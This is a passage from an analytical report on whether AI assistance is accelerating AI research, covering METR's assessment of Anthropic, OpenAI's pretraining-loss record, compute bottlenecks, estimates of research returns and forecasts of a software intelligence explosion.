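For R to be 2, m must be 1 + 1/s. Researchers must therefore now be finding better methods three times as fast if those methods supplied half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, giving each an exponent of 0.5. Making software progress two to three times faster through more labour alone would therefore take four to nine times as much labour, since the increase in labour must be the square of the speedup.

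The last step accounts for diminishing returns to research: each improvement tends to take more work than the last. A company that moves faster uses up its easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and compute growth were enough to keep progress steady. To sustain a faster pace for months without faster compute growth, the company needs an uplift that keeps rising. Cotra therefore puts today's figure at perhaps 10, but stresses that it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

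The doubling and the tenfold uplift can both be right because ten times the labour makes software progress much less than ten times faster, and software progress is only part of capability progress. The 3.5 from Greenblatt's formula is lower than Cotra's 10 mainly because it is the multiple of labour needed to double the pace of software progress alone, at the moment when the speed-up begins. The choice of exponent makes little difference. Making software progress 2.5 to 3 times faster takes 6.3 to 9 times the labour with an exponent of 0.5, and 5.3 to 7.4 times with 0.55.

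Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which agrees surprisingly well. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging their own speed with AI. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is far lower, though it covers only help with coding, in the second quarter of 2026. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make software progress about 1.7 times faster and capability progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times faster. If Kwa was right about the spring and METR is right about the autumn, either the uplift has grown several-fold in a few months or something besides AI labour has contributed a lot.

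Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that the other contribution could be experiment compute. Extra chips become more valuable when researchers get faster, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute along with its AI labour. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both doubles software progress, without requiring 3.5 times the labour. Tadepalli calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from the 80% that METR estimated to less than half.

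Having an incentive doesn't prove that the company acted on it. One of the three measures Anthropic released in September concerns how it allocates compute, and a longer record of that measure could settle much of the question. Even if Tadepalli is right, it seems odd to credit the chips with their full share. If Anthropic bought them because faster researchers could use them, it would have bought fewer without the AI.

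### Whether compute is a hard limit

Cotra's and Tadepalli's calculations both assume that enough extra labour can always substitute for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the opposing view that progress needs compute-heavy experiments and, beyond a certain point, may not get any faster without more computing power. The disagreement is about σ, the elasticity of substitution, which was applied earlier to coding and other work and here applies to labour and experiment compute.

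The stakes are easy to calculate. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, holds experiment compute fixed and changes only σ.

| σ | Labour needed to double software progress | Speed-up from ten times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | none | none |
| 0.5 | 11 times | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 times | 3.0 | 24 |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 3.5 | no limit |
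| 2.6 | 3.0 times | 5.1 | no limit |

If research labour doubles, any value of σ from 0.8 upwards gives nearly the same result. At 0.5, adding AI labour stops helping almost immediately. People who agree about the next year can therefore disagree completely about what a very large number of automated researchers would achieve later.

In 2025 the economists Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and research compute changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their first estimate was about 2.6, which would mean that compute and labour can easily replace each other. They then assumed that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had also grown enormously, so a company with far more compute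 could not run many more such experiments. On this assumption, their estimate of σ was about zero.

So the same data support either the top or the bottom row of the table, depending on what counts as an experiment. Four companies are also a small sample, and the method assumes that each one spends on staff and chips until an extra dollar brings the same benefit from either. A company that cannot find as many excellent researchers as it wants to hire violates that assumption.

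A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised the same objection to Greenblatt and Lifland. The commenter argued that the ten-million-fold growth in computing since AlexNet is weak evidence about bottlenecks, because the number of experiments near the frontier hardly grew. One reply in the same discussion was that a company could train its best models with a thousandth of the computing it could afford, run many experiments at close to that size, and give up only about four years' worth of progress in methods. The commenter agreed that this might work, but doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, because it was too limited for the experiments to reveal anything.

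Forethought's interviewees were just as divided. One noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Forethought asked them to imagine a company with thirty copies of each employee, each thinking thirty times faster than a person, which is 900 times the labour. The interviewees estimated that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast as it is now. With a λ of 0.5 for the copies, Greenblatt's formula makes software progress about 17 times faster, while the σ of 0.5 in the table would give about 2, so the interviewees' range includes both sides of the dispute. Five people reached through Forethought's professional contacts cannot settle that dispute, and Forethought thinks they best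 represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In a made-up example, a network design makes training 1.1 times more efficient in a small run and 4 times more efficient in one a hundred thousand times larger. Part of what looks like progress in methods would then come from bigger runs, and would stop if the runs stopped growing. Davidson expects the effect to be small, on the guess that companies measure their progress every few months. Training runs grow too little in that time to inflate the measurements much. Companies could test the guess by publishing the measurements.

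The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that progress in algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, in many cases far fewer, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

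If frontier training runs no longer have to grow, each increase in experiment compute allows more experiments at close to full size. The bottleneck would then ease as companies added chips, even on Whitfill and Wu's second assumption. A given increase in research labour also speeds up capability progress more when better methods supply a larger share of it. If methods supply 80% of the growth in effective compute, software progress has to be only 2.25 times as fast for capability progress to double. By Greenblatt's formula, that takes an initial uplift of about 4.4, well below the 5.3 to 7.4 calculated above.

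Kaplan's account does not show that labour can replace experiments. A company could also make great progress in methods by spending lavishly on testing them, and Kaplan's remark about compute suggests this explanation. The doubling at Anthropic is a more direct clue. On Cotra's figures, it required researchers to find compute multipliers at least 2.5 times faster, which is more than unlimited labour could achieve at a σ of 0.5. So if σ is that low, AI labour cannot have produced the doubling alone, and experiment compute must have grown faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In that time, further acceleration seems more likely to become more expensive than to reach a hard limit.

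### When more research does not mean more progress

These formulas treat research work as an input that always produces some progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputed this in September 2026, in response to Anthropic's index of how much of its research is led by AI. He argued that people tend to confuse delegating a task with automating it, and automating tasks with automating a whole process, and that an automated process may not bring faster progress.

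Narayanan's first piece of evidence is software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code. They ship products moderately faster, but they still employ engineers, and it is unclear whether the people who use the software are any better off. By default, he expects the same in AI research. AI can do any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the work between those tasks, which is hard to define but still essential.

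His second argument concerns what he calls the production-progress paradox, in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed down by most measures. People pursue output because it is visible at once, whereas real progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Narayanan expects AI to make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models will tend to have the same ideas.

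Research on computer science offers some support for the worry about sameness. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes a preprint by Beichen Lu and colleagues, who examined papers published between 1990 and 2025. Their results suggest that a major AI breakthrough draws so much attention to the winning approach that the range of ideas available for the next one shrinks. This is a hypothesis about how a field works and does not show that AI models are improving more slowly. Within a single project, the agents that Owen and Bye asked to invent a training technique produced output but made little progress.

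Another possible explanation for the slowdown in science is that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. In that case, scientists' growing productivity has prevented an even worse slowdown, and a sudden rise in productivity would still speed up progress. AI companies also find out sooner than most scientists whether an idea is good, because they can train a model with it and test what the model can do. A false lead that might survive for ten years in psychology could fail within weeks at Anthropic, at least if the idea was supposed to raise a model's test score.

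Measurements of the models are therefore a better reply to Narayanan than measurements of research output. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. It finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The loss would not have fallen faster if the company were only producing more code and more experiments.

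The figure still needs careful interpretation, because loss and capability do not always improve together. 机器之心 reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same pretraining loss, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. At OpenAI, by contrast, loss has recently improved far more than progress on an index of overall capability has accelerated. Readers cannot tell from either measure whether AI assistance was the cause.

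Narayanan himself says it is probably too early to tell whether the paradox will affect companies that let AI lead their research. If these companies come to share the same ideas, the damage may take years to appear, because sameness does serious harm only once the method everyone is working on stops improving. His objection is therefore stronger against forecasts for the 2030s than against the claim that progress has already sped up.

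## Whether the speed-up fades, holds or compounds

Once AI has made research faster, the pace could fade, hold or keep rising. It could keep rising through a feedback loop, in which better models do more research and that research produces better models. Diminishing returns to research counteract this loop.

### What r decides

Economists measure the balance between the two with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing, and cumulative research input is all the research done so far. If doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient, r is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice.

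Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI researchers lose nothing by working in parallel. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. At an r of 1.2, it takes 1.78 times as much research, which twice as many researchers finish in 0.89 times as long as the last doubling took, so progress speeds up. At an r of 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down.

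*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training efficiency has recently doubled about every 4.5 months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ten go as follows.

| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
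|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 5.4 years | 20 years |

Full automation would also bring a jump in pace at the start, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if models as good as human experts need no more computing power to run than today's. Suppose the jump were tenfold and r were 0.7, so that the speed-up fades. The pace would return to its old level after about a year, but by then software would be about 200 times as efficient, a gain that would have taken nearly three years at the old pace.

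### When people keep setting direction

If people still set the direction of research and their number stays fixed, their work limits how much faster software speeds up research. When direction-setting is an essential input with share s (its exponent in a Cobb-Douglas production function), doubling software efficiency multiplies research input by 2^(1−s) instead of 2. The loop then behaves as if r were multiplied by (1 − s).

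If r is 1.2 and s is 0.1, r(1 − s) is 1.08. The speed-up still compounds, but each doubling takes 0.95 times as long as the last instead of 0.89. If s is 0.3, r(1 − s) is 0.84 and the speed-up fades. It compounds only when s is below 1 − 1/r, which is one sixth when r is 1.2. Anthropic's estimate that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work would put the company below that threshold. The poor decisions that agents made when Kirgis and colleagues had them run a whole project alone suggest a larger share.

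If the elasticity of substitution between execution and direction-setting is below 1 (the Cobb-Douglas value), research output has a ceiling, and the loop must eventually fade unless past discoveries make new ones much easier to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive this result for experiment compute. They find that with an elasticity below 1, a software-only intelligence explosion is possible only if a constant number of human researchers could already have produced one.

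The share s can also shrink, since each new model may take over some choices that people used to make. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. At an r of 1.2, the loop would begin to compound once the human share fell below a sixth, and people could still be making the most important decisions at that point.

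### How a faster pace can hold

Researcher uplift has to keep rising just to hold a faster pace, which is partly why Cotra put today's figure as high as 10. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume in round numbers that software efficiency and research input (staff and computing together) have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. For software progress to go twice as fast, both must rise ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips still supply a factor of three, so AI must supply the other factor of three every year, on top of whatever produced the initial jump. If AI adds only labour, and labour has the weight of 0.55 that Greenblatt gives it, researcher uplift has to grow more than sevenfold a year.

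A feedback loop can provide this growth without being strong enough to compound. Let f be the strength of the loop, which is (1 − s) × r in the model above. If staff and computing keep growing as before, software progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − f) times its pace without feedback. If f is 0.5, the pace doubles and stays doubled. If f is 0.84, the value for an r of 1.2 and a human share of 0.3, progress ends up about six times as fast. Once f reaches 1, the pace never settles.

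Cunningham and colleagues call the loop past that threshold "self-sustaining acceleration", because AI alone can keep speeding up progress even if staff and computing stop growing. They try to place today's companies relative to the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With an r of 1, the loop sustains itself if a 6.5-point gain multiplies research productivity by 2.7, or about 15% per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

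The actual figure appears to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering. Since then, the index score of Claude models has risen by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold uplift. Even that uplift, which is very likely an overestimate, works out at only 9% per point. A loop of that strength has an f of about 0.56, which would eventually make software progress 2.3 times as fast. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is therefore not enough on its own to show that the loop has passed the threshold.

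The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. If uplift has risen from fourfold to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report, the effect would have passed 15% per point unless the models have gained more than about seven points since then. This test is generous because it treats researchers' uplift as if it applied to all of research, including experiment compute. Two of the nine economists who made the calculation, writing for METR (2026), call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

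### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency tripled every year while research input grew 2.5-fold, r would be ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) collects results from several fields, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.4 for training image-recognition models. For AI software as a whole, Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They adjusted the efficiency data upwards because better software also gives AI new abilities, and downwards because experiment compute is limited. Eth and Davidson consider anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable.

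In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI post, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the volume of published papers to measure research input in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1.

Chan and colleagues average across the three fields and calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half after full automation. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

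That timetable depends on λ as well as r. The averages include a λ of 1.4, so twice as many researchers do 2.6 times as much useful work. Greenblatt and Lifland assumed a λ of only 0.3 to 0.7. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take 3.7 years. It would also require software to become about 15 million times as efficient, compared with a few hundred times in Chan and colleagues' version. Software might well reach a practical limit before then.

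### Why the estimates are weak

Both growth rates are hard to measure. Language models use residual connections, which drew heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. Ho and Whitfill think including more academic research would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress.

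Computing is a bigger problem because companies acquired more chips while they were hiring more researchers, so an estimate may credit researchers with gains that came from the chips. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that counts both, using OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing has two thirds of the weight in research, r is just under 1.

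In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone drives the acceleration, and the number of chips hardly grows. The feedback then comes only through labour, which has a weight of one third in research input, so Ho and Whitfill multiply r by one third, just as a fixed human share s multiplies it by 1 − s. This puts all of their estimates below 1. The result depends heavily on the weight. With Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, their highest unweighted estimate, 1.9, becomes 1.05, and the loop barely compounds. If people also continue to do a tenth of the labour, it becomes 0.94, and the loop fades.

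Other gaps in the data could make the true r higher. Most estimates cover only pretraining and miss the gains from later training and better tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to more AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. If so, smarter models would strengthen the loop more than the formula predicts.

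Economists developed the formula for economies whose research input grows by a few percent a year. They have not tested it on anything close to a workforce that might grow a hundredfold in months. Since the known errors are large and point in both directions, the data do not strongly favour an r of 1.2 over 0.7.

### Limits that r leaves out

Taken literally, the formula produces infinite efficiency whenever r is above 1, because the doublings become shorter without limit. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and shows that it would require the time for each trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If building each new model takes three months, a company can go round the loop only four times a year, however large each improvement is.

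Progress could still be faster than exponential. If the first round doubled efficiency and each later round brought twice as many doublings as the one before, four rounds would bring fifteen doublings, or a gain of about 33,000-fold. Although finite, a gain that large would worry anyone trying to supervise the process. Companies can also shorten a round by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, as Chan and colleagues note, but nobody knows how far this can go.

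In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Companies can raise the limit with better ways to divide up work and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for teams of agents. If these methods improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual conclusions about r still hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower or does not happen at all, even if r is above 1.

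The speed-up can also fade because AI accelerates only some kinds of research. Suppose that half the cost of training a model comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it cannot. Even if AI made the first process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost would fall by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress is fast on one component and then stalls until AI learns to help with the next. AI would probably help first with work that has a quick numerical test, such as making code run faster. They also think acceleration would likely begin in narrow skills such as coding and mathematics, with slower gains where success is harder to check.

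### What forecasters expect

Forethought gives about even odds that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration after full automation, if people do not act to slow it down. Designing better chips and building more of them would add two more feedback loops, which together raise the odds to about 90%. These loops would be slower, because factories take years to build. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity (the point where the equations give an infinite result) within six years.

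Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which METR asked whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave it 8%. Fourteen months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled. The measures differ, and Anthropic may be ahead of other companies, but both groups' estimates were probably too low.

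*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, is the best-known prediction of a fast loop. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises it as AI systems improving themselves until, in just a few years, they reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. In November 2026, Cotra wrote that METR's findings naively point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected. By Cotra's extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year.

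Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding. The measured doubling doesn't show that it compounds, because it is a single ratio between two periods, and a loop with an f of 0.5, which never compounds, would produce the same ratio. A further doubling would be much stronger evidence, especially if it took less time than the first and the company had not sped up its hiring or chip purchases.

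Sceptics expect people to remain a bottleneck. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicts that within a few years AI will be reliable at many things it now does successfully only 1% to 5% of the time, and far better than people at finding bugs. It does not predict systems so intelligent that they transform whole fields, because software projects will still face much the same constraints.

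CSET distinguishes two versions of the sceptics' view. In one, a fixed set of tasks resists automation, which limits the overall speed-up (Amdahl's law) and keeps progress manageable. In the other, which CSET calls the "expanding pie", people repeatedly discover that further progress needs new kinds of human work. Anthropic's shortage of people to review code is an example of how automation can create such work. People remain central to the research in this version, but progress may still be very fast, so it offers little reassurance about speed.

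### Why the answer may come late

CSET's account comes from a closed workshop in July 2025 with leading researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government and universities. Those with strong opinions mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting a plateau. Both camps had the same evidence, but each could explain away whatever did not fit its view.

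For example, models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected rapid progress blamed the software that connected the models to the computer. Similarly, an increase in the share of automated tasks could mean that the rest will soon follow, or that AI has finished the easy ones and is about to stall. CSET concluded that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. The participants still broadly agreed that one was possible and that governments should start preparing.

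The measured acceleration has weakened the case for an early plateau, but it has not shown whether f is 0.5 or above 1. More detailed figures could narrow this down before a second doubling does. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

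## What has been measured inside AI companies

Most of what outsiders know about the pace of progress inside AI companies comes from two releases in November 2026. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text on 22 November. Both show progress speeding up, but readers can't calculate from either how much of the speedup AI caused. The public evidence about causes is mostly people's estimates of their own productivity, which a randomised trial from 2025 showed can be badly wrong.

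### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records and what staff said.

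The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated by when most employees could use them. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.

When the slope of such an index doubles, the yearly growth factor of effective compute much more than doubles. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and put the current slope at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier slope about 15. On Epoch's index, 6.5 points correspond to 2.7 times the effective compute. If a point is worth the same on Anthropic's version, effective compute used to grow about tenfold a year and now grows more than eightyfold.

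METR's estimate of the acceleration depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Task difficulty is a larger source of uncertainty, since nobody knows exactly how hard the benchmark tasks are. Anthropic's models are running out of tasks they cannot solve, and a rise from 90% to 95% may reflect a small or large improvement, depending on how hard the last tasks are. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well.

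METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison with other developers could be misleading instead.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding the newest unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. METR rejects that explanation, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. The difference matters for safety because a single jump catches overseers unprepared once,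 while a steeper slope gives them less time to respond to every later model.

Most of the METR team, but not all, settled on a doubling. Mowshowitz writes that the result surprised METR, and that Greenblatt, who had worked on the question for years, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. These tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so a company that trains on more of them can expect its benchmark scores to rise faster, even if its models don't improve as much at vague, open-ended work.

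Epoch AI found some evidence of this when it checked four measures of capability for acceleration. Progress on three of them sped up around when reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Progress on the fourth, built from a test called WeirdML, fitted a single straight line, with no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task. If so, part of the acceleration on the other measures reflects what companies chose to train for.

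Even if AI progress sped up only on well-specified tasks with an obvious test of success, there would be less time to prepare for some dangers, such as AI breaking into computer systems, which is a task of this kind. The limit to such tasks matters much more for forecasts that AI will soon take over setting research direction, where nobody can grade the answer quickly.

Reinforcement learning is also a rival explanation for the doubling itself. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents could do little research of their own. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in a running page of comments, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced large-scale reasoning training first. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024, but they show one of about the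 same size in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice, so the break METR found may be the same change reaching Anthropic later.

This objection is serious because it explains both the size and the timing of the change. OpenAI's faster trend after 2024 stayed roughly straight without much help from agents, so the pace can stay high for a year without a continuing cause such as AI help. METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace up since then.

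### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's figures come from a stage of training that reasoning methods do not touch. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The post gives the loss as log-perplexity, which is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece of text before seeing it, and N is the number of pieces. A perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the text that actually came next.

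Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is high largely because the first line falls so slowly. At 0.022 a year, it drops by only about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026. The loss fell by as much from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, so it must have fallen very little in the three years after GPT-4. Today's rate is at most about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

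In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes an explanation for the long stall and sudden recovery that does not require AI assistance. gw points out that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used computing power it had not been able to use before. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

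If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI help is the cause, the fall should continue or steepen. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is correct.

The test text is another reason for caution. It comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so if a company put more code into its training data, loss on this text would fall faster than loss on ordinary prose. If the sample includes code written by recent OpenAI models, later models from the same family may also predict it unusually well.

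Low loss also does not translate directly into capability. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. In December METR offered a possible explanation for why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broader capability indexes did not. The idea, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, whereas most benchmarks let it write thousands of pieces before it answers. A model could be much better at predicting the next piece but no better at building on its own reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

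The two companies' records differ in what they measure, when the break occurs and which ordinary explanation fits. Late reasoning training cannot explain OpenAI's loss, and a pretraining backlog at OpenAI cannot explain Anthropic's index. AI help could explain both, which is some evidence for it. But both companies were changing many things at once during these months, so it would not be very surprising if the two breaks had separate causes.

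### How much METR credits to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority, perhaps about 80%, of Anthropic's current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate. The overall speed-up from AI would then be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. METR would also not be surprised if the pace were only 1.3 times the old rate, in which case the same 80% share would give an overall speed-up of about 1.2.

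METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It calls its judgement about the other possible causes substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about them. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because coding them would have taken a day or two, and that they now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though they saw "signs of life". METR's account is therefore mainly about AI that helps people do research, as is the argument about junior research.

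The index started to climb faster in October 2025, before most of the automation took place. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research as late as February 2026, although AI can help a good deal without leading, and engineers were already merging more code by the end of 2025. If the pace held steady at 1.9 all year while AI's share of the credit grew to 80%, then the other causes must have faded at about the same rate as AI help increased. A simpler explanation is that the pace kept rising through the year and the straight line averages over the rise, which would put the October 2026 pace above 1.9. There are too few published scores to tell which happened.

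METR may have evidence on this point that it cannot publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful, because faster research should appear there first.

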